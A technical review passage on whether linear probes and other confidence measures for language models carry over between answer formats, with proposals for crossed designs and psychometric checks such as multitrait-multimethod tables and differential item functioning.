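Suppose a state had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. The direction *w* is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1), so a new question with the state (2.6, 5) is 0.6 past the midpoint along *w*, on the side of the right answers. The second number doesn't matter, because its average is the same in both groups.

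The best layer differs between models. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose it, and selected layer 14 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B and layer 76 of 80 for Llama 3.3 70B. Choosing the layer on the test questions would exaggerate the result, because the highest score among many layers is partly due to chance.

Answer format can also affect the labels used to train a probe. In the data for *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), the stored labels marked a correct "true" as wrong if the question called for "yes", and also marked as wrong every answer that the grader couldn't parse. A probe trained on such labels partly learns to predict which answers are in a form the grader doesn't accept.

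### What the last token contains

Researchers often use the hidden state at the last token. That state can draw only on the text up to that point, so the information it can contain depends on the format. At the end of the Rosenblatt question alone, it may reflect how familiar the award is and perhaps a candidate name. After a list of options, it can also reflect how Sugeno compares with Hinton, Hopfield and Kohonen. Just before the answer, it may mostly encode an option letter, as Wong and colleagues found. After written reasoning, it can reflect anything the model wrote, including "so it must have been Hinton".

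*Why2Speak* (2026) points out that a hidden state taken after the reasoning may just copy information from the text. If a probe on that state agrees with the model's written explanation, that doesn't show that the hidden states represented the explanation before the reasoning began.

Hidden states from late in a model's reasoning can predict correctness much better than early ones. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, had Llama 3.1 8B solve school mathematics problems from GSM8K in numbered steps, and used its hidden states to predict whether the final answer would be right. States from the first two or three steps gave an average AUROC of about 0.63, no better than counting the steps (0.65). States from the end of the reasoning gave 0.83. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found almost no gain in another small model, with an AUROC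 of 0.787 after the first step and 0.800 after the whole trace. That comparison used only 89 traces, so each figure could easily be off by 0.1.

The spread of a model's answers may be easier to predict in advance than their correctness. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) found that probes could predict semantic entropy from both the last token of the prompt and the second-last token of the answer. Token position may therefore affect probes for spread differently from probes for correctness.

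A good AUROC in each of two formats doesn't show that the hidden states carry the same signal in both. In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) got AUROCs of 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions and 0.88 on open-ended ones. But they trained a separate probe for each format, and on the open-ended questions the model also had to judge its own answer. Testing whether the signal is shared requires training a probe on one format and applying it unchanged to the other.

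### Seven datasets in three response formats

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, ran the broadest test of this kind. They used three short-answer datasets (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), two yes-or-no datasets (BoolQ and StrategyQA) and two multiple-choice datasets (CommonsenseQA and ARC). Models answered about 1,000 questions from each dataset without reasoning. The researchers extracted 19 sets of features as the model wrote each answer, trained a linear probe on each feature set using 80% of the questions, and tested it on the rest.

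Most features in the table are averages over the answer's tokens. The lookback ratio is the share of each attention head's attention that goes to the prompt rather than to the answer so far (an attention head is a component that weighs earlier tokens). "Internal variance" consists of three numbers. Two measure how much the hidden states differ between layers, and the third is the entropy of the next-token probabilities.

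| Features | Same dataset | Other dataset, same format | Other format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, average over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Hidden state, last token and layer | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Highest token probability | 0.572 | 0.585 | 0.571 |

The AUROCs in the first column are averages over five models, while those in the other two come from Qwen-3-8B alone. The last two columns are directly comparable, but small differences between either of them and the first column mean little. When the format changed, the AUROC for hidden states fell by 0.16 to 0.19, and the AUROC for the lookback ratio fell almost to chance. Internal variance did worse than the raw hidden states within a dataset, but its AUROC fell by almost nothing when the format changed.

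The way the lookback ratio is calculated may partly explain why a probe that uses it can fail to carry over between formats. At the first token of an answer there is no earlier answer text, so the ratio is 1 by definition, whatever the model knows. This fixed value affects the average more in short answers than in long ones. A probe trained on names of varying length could therefore learn patterns that mean something else when every answer has the form "Answer: C".

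Some features did worse than chance. A probe that used only entropy had an AUROC of 0.42 across formats, which would be 0.58 with its scores reversed. With a single number as input, the probe learns little more than whether high values go with right or wrong answers, and this can differ between datasets. Srey and colleagues give the same explanation for a measure of variation between layers that scored 0.53 within datasets and 0.66 across formats. The higher score does not show that changing the format improved the measure.

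These results don't isolate the effect of format. TriviaQA mostly tests recall, StrategyQA requires inference, and BoolQ supplies a passage to read, so changing the format also changed the task. Guessing succeeds half the time on yes-or-no questions and almost never on short-answer ones, which makes "right" a noisier label for yes-or-no questions. SciQ was originally multiple-choice, so the study could have asked the same questions with and without options, but it used only the short-answer version. The transfer results also come from a single training run.

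Small neural networks got better results than linear probes from some weak features within a dataset, but they generally did worse on new datasets. Adding more labels didn't help much, since most of the gain within a dataset came from the first 128 to 256 examples. The probes' outputs were poorly calibrated even within a dataset. The probe trained on average hidden states ranked answers better than internal variance did, but its expected calibration error was higher (0.227 against 0.154).

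### Reasoning prompts and long texts

Srey and colleagues also changed the prompt while keeping the questions the same. On the two multiple-choice sets, they had Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B answer directly, after one sentence of reasoning, or after reasoning step by step. Accuracy didn't fall with reasoning, but the probes often got worse. The probes were generally weakest after one sentence of reasoning and partly recovered with step-by-step reasoning. But on a set of harder mathematics problems, reasoning improved both Gemma's answers and the probes.

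They suggest that a single sentence adds stock phrases with little information about correctness, while a long trace adds more useful content, which is diluted when features are averaged over all tokens. To check for dilution, they averaged over only the answer's tokens. This helped some hidden-state features but badly hurt several probability-based ones, so dilution is at most part of the explanation.

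The hardest test used long text. Three models wrote up to 512 tokens about people, cities, films and other subjects, and another model split the texts into single factual claims. Probes trained only on the seven sets of short answers then scored each claim. The AUROCs below are averages over eight subject areas. The methods in the last two rows needed no training.

| Score | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
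|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on last hidden state | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Probe on lookback ratio | 0.614 | 0.486 | 0.622 |
| Probe on internal variance | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Token entropy | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |

Srey and colleagues conclude that structured probes keep a useful signal in long text. However, the internal-variance probe, which uses token entropy as one of its three inputs, did no better than token entropy alone in any of the three models. The signal that carried over may therefore have come mostly from the entropy, which can be computed without a probe.

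For comparison, a probe trained on the last hidden states of 256 claims from Qwen's biographies had an AUROC of 0.78 on other claims from the same set, but only 0.62 on claims from the eight other areas. Changes in subject matter and prompt wording can therefore substantially lower a probe's AUROC even when the format stays the same. The labels may account for some of the gap, because the judge model had reference texts only for the original set of biographies.

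### Depth and the words of the question

Ghosh and colleagues examined where in the network a signal appears. They used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, including 7-billion versions with and without chat training. They ran each model on 500 questions from each of six sets, for 30 combinations of model and question set. Three sets tested factual recall: popular subjects from PopQA, obscure subjects from PopQA, and SimpleQA. The other three tested math, using GSM8K and the easier and harder levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

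All six sets are open-ended, so the study compares tasks rather than formats of the same question. Its probes also predict the consistency of the model's answers rather than their correctness.

The researchers trained probes at 21 depths, from the input to the last layer, and recorded the first depth at which the AUROC was at least 0.65 and remained so at the next depth. Across the 24 usable combinations, that depth averaged 7% of the way through the network for recall and 28% for mathematics. This could mean that signs of a gap in the model's memory appear almost at once, while signs of a problem's difficulty appear only after the model has done some work on it.

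The details don't fit that account well. GSM8K's school problems reached the threshold late, at 30% to 60%, but the hardest competition problems reached it at 5% in three models and at 15% in the fourth. Without GSM8K, the gap between recall and mathematics shrinks from 21 points to 13, with a 95% interval from 1 to 26. The researchers also designed the 21-depth analysis after seeing that their original five-depth test supported the gap only marginally.

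The wording of the questions may be a simpler explanation. Ghosh and colleagues' word-only classifier uses TF-IDF features, which are counts of the words in a question, with less weight given to words that many questions share. At the depth where the probe first became informative, it did no better than this classifier in 12 of the 24 combinations.

In 14 of their combinations, the probe reached the threshold at 5% depth, and in all of them the word counts alone had an AUROC above 0.65. In the six combinations where the word counts fell short of 0.65, the probe reached the threshold at depths from 15% to 60%. The depth at which a probe becomes informative may therefore mostly reflect how predictive the wording is. Early layers contain the words in a form that a linear probe can use, so the probe can be informative there without any self-assessment by the model.

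At its best depth, the probe beat the word counts in all 24 combinations, averaging 0.88 on recall against 0.81. But Ghosh and colleagues had excluded combinations where no depth beat the word counts, and choosing the best of 21 depths somewhat inflates the probe's score. The hidden states probably add some information beyond the words, but how much is uncertain.

In the same study, the researchers asked models to express confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and by choosing whether to answer or pass. When models had the option to pass, a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The researchers had required correlations of at least 0.60 between the three measures. The correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and passing, and −0.07 between numbers and passing. Under this scoring, answering is worthwhile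 when confidence is above two-thirds, yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more. Also, 87% of the numbers were 90 or more, which left little variation to correlate with the other two measures.

In the comparison on 842 questions described earlier, the probe came between stated confidence and sampling agreement:

| Score | ECE | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (verbal labels) | 0.033 | 0.032 |
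| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.064 |

Ranking the scores by ECE gives the exact reverse of ranking them by resolution. A probe that had lost its signal and scored every question near the average accuracy could still have a low ECE, so ECE alone could make it appear to have transferred well between formats.

### The question's difficulty or the model's state

A probe that predicts correctness before the model answers may have picked up only that some questions are hard for everybody. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested this with six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took the state at the end of the question and compared their probe with a classifier that received only an embedding of the question, a list of numbers that a separate OpenAI model computes from the text. Both learned from TriviaQA. Averaging the published AUROCs over the six models gives:

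| Test questions | Question text only | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| GSM8K | 0.57 | 0.56 |

On TriviaQA, a classifier using only the text did slightly better than the probe, and a more flexible text classifier did better still, at 0.86. The probe did better on four of the other five datasets. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden state contains a transferable signal of the model's own competence that the text does not.

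The transfer is evidence that the probe learned more than the topics of TriviaQA questions, but it doesn't rule out that the probe detects how difficult a question is. For one model, the right answers with the highest scores were the birth years of Darwin and Einstein, which almost any model gets right. A probe that picked up how famous a person is from the hidden state would transfer well without using any information specific to that model. One could test whether the direction found in one model predicts that model's errors better than another model's.

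The models' "I don't know" answers had very low scores, which the researchers take as evidence that the direction captures confidence. However, they had labeled these answers as wrong in the training data, which trained the probe to give them low scores. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) explains why refusals may be easier to predict than errors. The model's own computation determines whether it refuses, so its state must contain that information, but an answer's correctness depends on the world and need not be represented in the model. In that study, the hidden state predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points better than the best features of the prompt, and 2.5 points worse on obscure items.

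Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question holds difficulty constant. A question-only probe can't tell the two answers apart, because it gives both the same score. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) probed hidden states after the model had begun to write but before it stated an answer. The probe picked the right attempt in 71% of 237 pairs, so it detected more than difficulty. But a word-count classifier given the same 48 tokens of text was right in 76%, so the text already contained the information that separated right attempts from wrong ones.

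Srey and colleagues found something similar in long texts. They passed Qwen3-8B's claims through a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and ran the internal-variance probe on the smaller model's activations. The probe had an AUROC of 0.687, compared with 0.681 on Qwen3-8B's own activations. Since the probe works about as well on another model's activations, its score can't depend much on information found only in the model that wrote the text.

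### What transfer can and cannot show

If a probe trained only on bare questions also ranks the same questions well when options are listed, the two formats must share some information that predicts correctness. That information could be the model's uncertainty, how well known the subject is, or an error in the labels. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that labels from simple grading rules can create a probe signal that survives transfer tests. For example, if the graders in both formats tend to reject long answers, a probe that detects length will transfer. The same study found that ten features of the visible answer matched or beat hidden-state probes on generated answers.

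A cut-off may also fail to transfer even when the ranking does. The TriviaQA direction ranked Ministral 8B's answers about cities with an AUROC of 0.84, but with a cut-off chosen on TriviaQA, it classified only 50% of them correctly. A direction and cut-off learned from the city questions classified 77% correctly.

Failed transfer is harder to interpret, because the probe may have caused the failure. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) trained a probe on states from prompts where a model judged an answer with "Yes" or "No", then applied it to prompts that called for A or B. With a strong penalty on large weights, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on the original format and 0.81 and 0.80 on the two orders of A and B. With a weak penalty, it was 0.79 on the original format but 0.69 and 0.62 on the others. The model and its states were the same in both cases, so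 someone who had tried only the weak penalty might have wrongly concluded that the signal depends on the response format.

Differences in wording can also limit how well a probe transfers. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a probe trained on one set of medical questions transferred poorly to another. Its score reached 0.727, close to its original level, after the program that had written the training texts rewrote 100 of the new questions and their answers in the style of those texts.

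Sun and colleagues came closest to changing only the format. Their predictor of correctness had an AUROC of 0.87 on GSM8K when the model had to number its steps, but 0.60 on the same benchmark when the model could format its reasoning freely. Even on different, harder mathematics problems, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.73 when the steps were numbered. The drop on GSM8K might mean that hidden states reflect correctness differently when the model writes freely. Alternatively, the predictor may have received states from the wrong tokens, because without step markers the researchers had to take them at paragraph breaks or the ends of sentences.

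Probes trained on different datasets often point in nearly perpendicular directions, and *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) takes this as evidence against a universal representation of truth. But perpendicular probes can give similar scores. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state both rise with the subject's fame and correlate at 0.8. A probe that uses only the first is perpendicular to one that uses only the second, yet their scores also correlate at 0.8. The angle between two probes is therefore weaker evidence of whether they detect the same signal than their scores on the same questions.

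*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends reporting the original probe's results next to those of a probe retrained in the new condition. If only the retrained probe works, the new format still contains a usable signal, but it may not be the signal the original probe found. If neither works, a linear probe can't find the signal at that token and layer, though it may still be present elsewhere in the model.

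## How to test whether a measure means the same thing across formats

Many experiments so far changed the questions, the grader or the instructions along with the format, so their results could have several causes. A crossed design avoids this by asking every question in every format and applying every measure to the answers. Researchers can then use methods from educational testing to check whether a confidence score means the same thing in each format.

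### A crossed design

Suppose a researcher has 500 questions that each have one correct answer and can be worded the same with or without options. A model answers every question with and without options, and in each case with and without written reasoning. Twenty runs in each of these four conditions give 40,000 answers. The researcher records the token confidence and stated confidence for each answer, and measures sampling agreement across the 20 runs of each question in each condition. The researcher can also save the hidden states, train a probe on those from one condition, and test it on the others.

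The prompts should differ only in the options and the request for reasoning. All four prompts should include the same instruction to keep the final answer short, because that instruction alone had a large effect on token confidence in Kim and Kang's experiments. The options should rotate among the letters from run to run. Each question should also have two sets of distractors, one plausible and one easy to rule out. If confidence in the answer is higher with the easy set, the options must be the cause, since the question and the model are the same.

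Rewording a prompt can change results even when the format stays the same, so the crossed design needs to measure the effect of rewording alone. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) did this when it ranked 31 models under six alternative ways of scoring multiple-choice questions. It compared each of these rankings, and one from a reworded version of the ordinary prompt, with the ranking from ordinary scoring. Deducting points for wrong answers hardly changed the ranking, but having models eliminate wrong options or spread probability over all the options changed it more than rewording did. In the crossed design, a correlation of 0.80 between formats would suggest a format effect if two wordings of one format correlate at 0.95, but not if they also correlate at 0.80.

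One grading rule should cover all four conditions. If the model writes out the text of its chosen option as well as the letter, the same judge can mark every answer without knowing whether the model saw options. Separately, wrong reference answers make justified confidence look like overconfidence. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such errors by finding questions on which stronger models agreed with the reference less often than weaker ones. Of the 200 most suspicious reference answers, 95% were wrong according to the combined judgments of several strong models.

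The researcher should use half of the runs to estimate how often the model answers each question correctly and the other half to measure its confidence. If the same runs were used for both, and the model happened to give the correct answer, "Michio Sugeno", unusually often, its success rate and its sampling agreement would both rise by chance. The two would then look more closely related than they are.

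### Checking each score before comparing formats

A comparison between formats is of little use if the score carries no information in one of them. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, proposes a check modeled on the validity scales of personality tests, which catch people who answer "true" to everything. It needs only a table of right and wrong answers at high and low confidence. Here is an invented one for 1,000 answers, 70% of them right:

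| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 560 | 90 |
| Low confidence | 140 | 210 |

The screen computes two error rates. *L* is the share of wrong answers with high confidence, here 90/300 = 0.30. *Fp* is the share of right answers with low confidence, here 140/700 = 0.20. A third number, called RBS, compares how often right and wrong answers get low confidence:

$$\mathrm{RBS}=Fp-(1-L)=0.20-0.70=-0.50$$

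A negative value means low confidence is more common among wrong answers than correct ones, as it should be. For a score with only two levels, AUROC is (1 − RBS)/2, which is 0.75 here.

A score is Invalid if *L* is at least 0.95, *Fp* is at least 0.50 or RBS is above zero, provided that the confidence interval rules out chance. It is Valid only if the whole interval for RBS lies below zero. Most other cases are Indeterminate. An AUROC of 0.50 doesn't distinguish a model that is confident in everything from one that doubts everything, but *L* and *Fp* do. The first model may need to be asked for its confidence differently, while the second may only need a lower cut-off.

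The verdict depends on the number of errors, which usually differs between formats. The screen can certify that a model is confident in nearly all its wrong answers only if the model makes at least 35 errors, or 139 if *L* is exactly 0.95. Suppose a model has high confidence in 97% of its errors in both formats. If it makes 50 errors on 500 questions with options and 200 without them, its score is Indeterminate with options and Invalid without them, even though *L* is the same. Even within one format, only 6 of the 20 models that Cacioli tested with keep-or-withdraw decisions reliably got the same verdict from a random half of the questions.

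The cut-off for high confidence matters as much. Cacioli applied the screen to the confidence percentages that 33 models stated on MMLU questions. With a cut-off of 50, 24 models' scores were Invalid because almost every answer counted as high-confidence. With cut-offs of 90 to 95, 28 or 29 were Valid. Researchers should therefore choose the cut-off in advance and report it. A Valid score also means only that the stated confidence did better than chance. Gemma 3 12B passed at a cut-off of 95, although its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.505.

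Cacioli's first version of the paper reported that DeepSeek-R1 was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. That result came from 71 questions that the model had declined to answer. The software had recorded these non-answers as confident, and the grader had counted them as errors. Comparisons between formats can go wrong in the same way, because models decline open-ended questions much more often than multiple-choice ones. Researchers should exclude declined and unreadable answers from the table and report how many there were in each format.

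### The multitrait-multimethod table

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations into one table. Researchers can then check both convergent validity (measures of the same trait should correlate across methods) and discriminant validity (those correlations should be higher than the ones between different traits). If different traits correlate highly whenever they are measured by the same method, the scores depend partly on the method.

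A multitrait-multimethod comparison can treat question format as the method. In *Multitrait-Multimethod Comparisons of Selected and Constructed Response Assessments of Language Achievement*, Stevens and Clauser compared about 4,000 American schoolchildren's scores on a multiple-choice language test and a written essay, which were supposed to measure the same skills, such as word usage and punctuation. Scores for the same skill in different formats had an average correlation of only 0.373, barely higher than the 0.368 for different skills in different formats. Scores for different skills in the same format had an average correlation of 0.641. The children wrote the essay in the next school year, on a different task, so the low correlation between formats can't be attributed entirely to format. But correcting for plausible amounts of noise raised the same-skill correlation only to between 0.53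 and 0.63.

One can apply this to a language model by replacing traits with measures of confidence and computing the correlations over questions. The numbers below are invented. Those in brackets are reliabilities, which can be estimated from the repeated runs.

| | Stated, options | Agreement, options | Stated, open | Agreement, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, options | (0.64) | | | |
| Agreement, options | 0.45 | (0.81) | | |
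| Stated, open | 0.48 | 0.32 | (0.64) | |
| Agreement, open | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.43 | (0.81) |

Stated confidence correlates with itself across formats at 0.48, only slightly more than it correlates with agreement within a format (0.45 and 0.43). Stated confidence is the noisier measure, and dividing by the reliabilities to correct for noise widens the gap. The corrected correlations are 0.75 across formats and 0.63 and 0.60 with agreement in the same format. Sampling agreement has a corrected correlation with itself across formats of only 0.51. Adding answer options therefore changes how agreement ranks the questions more than switching from agreement to stated confidence within a format would.

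The table can't show by itself that stated confidence is the better measure. Campbell and Fiske's traits were different properties, while stated confidence and agreement are supposed to reflect the same one, so they should correlate highly. Stated confidence could also rank questions similarly across formats just because the model habitually gives, say, 95% for history and 85% for chemistry. Researchers can check for this by adding rows for properties that confidence shouldn't merely duplicate, such as the subject's fame and the length of the question. If stated confidence correlates with fame in both formats about as highly as it correlates with itself across them, fame may explain its stability. The low correlations that Ghosh and colleagues found between ways of expressing confidence suggest that many real tables would fail even the basic comparisons.

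### Differential item functioning for confidence

A correlation can be high even if one format raises confidence on every question. Differential item functioning (DIF) can detect such a shift, because it compares cases that match on something other than the score under test. Here each case is a question in a particular format, such as the Rosenblatt question with options. The matching variable is the success rate *s*, the share of runs in which the model answers that question correctly in that format. With *H* = 1 for high confidence and *F* for the format, there is no DIF if

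$$P(H=1\mid s,F)=P(H=1\mid s)$$

In the following invented example, the researcher sorts the cases into two groups, one with low success rates and one with high, and measures confidence once per case.

| Success rate | Format | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Multiple-choice | 60 | 40 |
| Low | Open-ended | 30 | 70 |
| High | Multiple-choice | 90 | 10 |
| High | Open-ended | 80 | 20 |

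The odds of high confidence are 3.5 times as high with options in the low group, and 2.25 times as high in the high group. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines them. Both groups have 200 cases, so the group sizes cancel:

$$\alpha_{\mathrm{MH}}=\frac{60\times70+90\times20}{40\times30+10\times80}=\frac{6000}{2000}=3$$

At the same success rate, the odds of high confidence are about three times as high when the model is given answer options. This is −2.58 on the Educational Testing Service's scale, far outside the negligible range. The odds ratio is 3.5 in the low-success group and 2.25 in the high-success group, a difference that could easily be due to chance with this many cases. But options raise the rate of high confidence by 30 percentage points in the low group and only 10 in the high group, so format matters most for questions the model often gets wrong.

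Unlike ordinary differential item functioning (DIF) analysis, this test treats questions as the cases instead of students, formats as the groups, and high confidence as the outcome instead of a right answer, so it tests the confidence measure rather than an exam question. The same questions also appear in each group, but the usual standard errors assume that cases are unrelated. A bootstrap that resamples whole questions, with all their formats and runs, accounts for this.

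Matching on success rate can test whether confidence in being right depends on format, but it is a poor way to test semantic entropy as a measure of spread, because success rate does not measure spread. A model that picks evenly among ten wrong names is far more uncertain than one that always repeats the same wrong name, but both have a success rate of zero.

### When the matching variable depends on format

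Guessing raises the success rate when a question comes with options. A model that guesses blindly among four options whenever it can't recall the answer reaches 40% success by recalling only 20% of the answers, compared with 40% without options. Matching questions on success rate therefore pairs multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones that the model knows better. If confidence depended only on knowledge, the open-ended questions would get high confidence more often. The invented counts show the opposite, so correcting for guessing would make the gap larger.

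Noise in the success rates can also create apparent DIF, as it can with students' test scores. If the average success rate is 0.70 with options and 0.35 without them, and the measured rates have a reliability of 0.80, then among cases with the same measured rate, the multiple-choice ones will have true rates 0.07 higher on average. More runs reduce this error, but a model at temperature zero gives almost the same answer each time, so the researcher would need to vary the wording or the order of the options instead.

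Every matching variable has drawbacks. Matching each case on success in its own format shows whether equally reliable answers get equal confidence. Subtracting the expected gain from guessing comes closer to matching on what the model knows, but the usual formula assumes blind guessing, and models can often rule out some options. Matching both formats on open-ended success compares each question roughly with itself, but part of any rise in confidence when options are given is then justified, because options make right answers more likely. A format effect that appears with all three methods is less likely to be an artefact of matching.

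### A precedent with translated questions

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, ran a DIF analysis in which language models were the test-takers and translations took the place of formats. They gave 102 models 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models 400 questions from a multilingual version of MMLU in seven languages. For each language, they fitted the one-parameter model

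$$P(\text{right})=\sigma(\theta_i-b_j)$$

Here $b_j$ is the difficulty of question *j*, and $\theta_i$ is the ability of model *i*. The researchers then looked for questions that became harder or easier in translation by more than the overall change for that language.

Comparing a question's difficulty across languages requires a common scale, because even when the same models take every version, a model may be much less able in Swahili than in English. Dhar and colleagues used as anchors the quarter of the questions whose difficulty rank changed least across languages. Aligning the anchors' difficulties removes the overall difference between two languages, so any remaining shift is specific to the individual question. Comparing formats poses the same problem, since almost every model does worse without answer options.

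On average, 48.3% of the tested mathematics problems and 31.8% of the MMLU questions had significant DIF relative to English. In Swahili, the shares were 63% and 69%. Across both sets, the average shift corresponded to a change of about 22 percentage points in the chance of a right answer. Difficulty rankings still correlated at about 0.5 between pairs of languages, so many questions in a benchmark can change substantially in difficulty even when the overall rankings are moderately correlated.

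The anchors are a weak point because Dhar and colleagues chose them for being stable in the same data, and stable ranks don't rule out a shift that all the anchors shared. The results also conflict on which subjects translate well. Difficulty rankings were more consistent across languages in science and medicine than in other subjects, but the highest rate of DIF, 45.1%, was in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and the lowest, 23.5%, was in the humanities. One possible reason is that the models' results varied more on the science questions, which makes shifts easier to detect.

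Guessing would make the same method harder to apply to formats. Suppose a language model has a 20% chance of knowing the answer to a hard question and an 80% chance for an easy one. If it guesses blindly among four options when it doesn't know, its success rates rise to 40% and 85%. On the log-odds scale of $b_j$, the hard question gets easier by 0.98 and the easy one by 0.35. The one-parameter model has no term for guessing, so it would show DIF on hard questions even if the options' only effect were to allow guessing. Dhar and colleagues also fitted a model with a guessing parameter, but they had too few language models to test that parameter for each question.

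The study measured accuracy, not confidence. Replacing "right" with "highly confident" in the formula would make $\theta_i$ a model's general tendency to be confident. This would show which questions models answer with unusual confidence in one format. Matching on success rates instead shows whether the format changes one model's confidence across many questions.

The number of models matters less than how closely they are related. Many open models share training data or come from the same base model, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If *n* models have residuals (the parts of their results that ability and difficulty don't explain) with an average correlation of *r*, they carry roughly as much information about a question's average result as

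$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent models. For 100 models and a correlation of only 0.10, that is about nine. Land and Bikel reduced the problem by choosing 114 models such that no two had right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.80 or more. That removes near-copies, but the highest remaining correlation was 0.78. All of Dhar and colleagues' models also had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so their rates of DIF may not apply to the largest current systems.

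If a study covers five or ten models, analysing each one separately on many questions is better than treating them as a sample of all language models. The results then apply to those models, and agreement between models from different developers gives some reason to expect similar results in other models.

### When invariance and calibration conflict

Suppose the crossed design gives the best possible result for invariance: in both formats, 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones get high confidence. Cacioli's *L*, *Fp* and RBS are then the same in both formats, and so is the AUROC of 0.75. But if the model is right 70% of the time with options and 35% without them, a high-confidence answer has a different chance of being right in each format. With an accuracy of π, that chance is

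$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{high})=\frac{0.8\,\pi}{0.8\,\pi+0.3\,(1-\pi)}$$

| | Multiple-choice (π = 0.70) | Open-ended (π = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, among high-confidence answers | 86% | 59% |
| Right, among low-confidence answers | 40% | 13% |

In both formats, the model gives high confidence to 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so the measure is invariant. High confidence is less reliable without options only because more of the answers are wrong. For high confidence to mean 86% correct in the open-ended format too, the model would have to give it to only 7% of wrong answers while still giving it to 80% of right ones. The measure would then no longer be invariant, because how often wrong answers got high confidence would depend on the format.

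Roger Millsap analysed this conflict for psychological tests in 1997, and Borsboom (2006) summarizes the result in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*. If two groups differ in their average level of a trait, an unbiased test of that trait will generally need a different equation for each group to predict an outcome. A test that predicts the outcome equally well for both groups with the same equation is therefore generally biased. Borsboom complains that psychologists kept citing equal prediction as evidence of an unbiased test after Millsap published this result.

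A measure can also have neither property. If 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones got high confidence in the open-ended format, the measure would respond differently in the two formats. Its high-confidence answers would also be right only 45% of the time, compared with 86% with options. When accuracy differs between formats, a researcher who finds equal calibration should look for a difference between the formats in how often right and wrong answers get high confidence.

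The example treats being right as the property that confidence measures. If the property is instead a continuous degree of knowledge, even the 80% may change between formats. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, considered an unbiased test with a single cut-off for two groups with different averages but the same spread. In the higher-scoring group, the test selects a larger share of the qualified people, and a larger share of those it selects are qualified. Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, corrected and generalized some of these results. For language models, the right answers in an easier format may include more that the model knows well, so a larger share of them can pass the cut-off without any format bias. Unequal shares of confident right answers therefore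 do not establish bias on their own, which is a reason to match on success rates as well as on single outcomes.

A study can examine both measurement and prediction in the same data, though Millsap wrote in 2007 that this was "extremely rare". *High-Stakes Testing Case Study* (Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues, 2019) did so using scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, and first-year grades at 176 colleges. It rejected measurement invariance between Black and White students on the mathematics section in 74.5% of the student cohorts. Black students scored almost a third of a standard deviation lower on that section than White students with the same underlying ability. After correction for measurement error, almost a quarter of the apparent differences in how well scores predicted grades were no longer statistically significant. A study that compared only the predictions would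 have missed the bias in the mathematics score and overstated how often predictions differed. The crossed design allows both analyses because it records confidence and correctness in every format.

### Whether useful predictions are enough

An engineer might object that a score doesn't need to mean the same thing across formats as long as it identifies wrong answers. A hospital deciding which answers a doctor should check doesn't need a theory of confidence. It can have experts mark a sample of open-ended answers, find that 59% of the high-confidence ones are right, and set its rules accordingly. With 200 marked high-confidence answers, the standard error of that figure would be about 3.5 percentage points.

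For that purpose, recalibrating in each format is enough, as long as the format, the prompt and the mix of questions stay the same and the score still ranks answers usefully. The hospital can treat the two formats as separate instruments with separate cut-offs. It would prefer a biased measure to an invariant one if the biased measure caught more errors.

The recalibrated numbers stop being correct when the questions change. If harder questions lower open-ended accuracy from 35% to 20%, only 40% of high-confidence answers will be right, even though the model still gives high confidence to 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the hospital has evidence that those two rates are stable, it can calculate the new figure from the new accuracy alone. Otherwise, it has to mark a new sample of answers together with their confidence scores. Invariance is therefore useful when applying a score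 in a setting with few marked answers.

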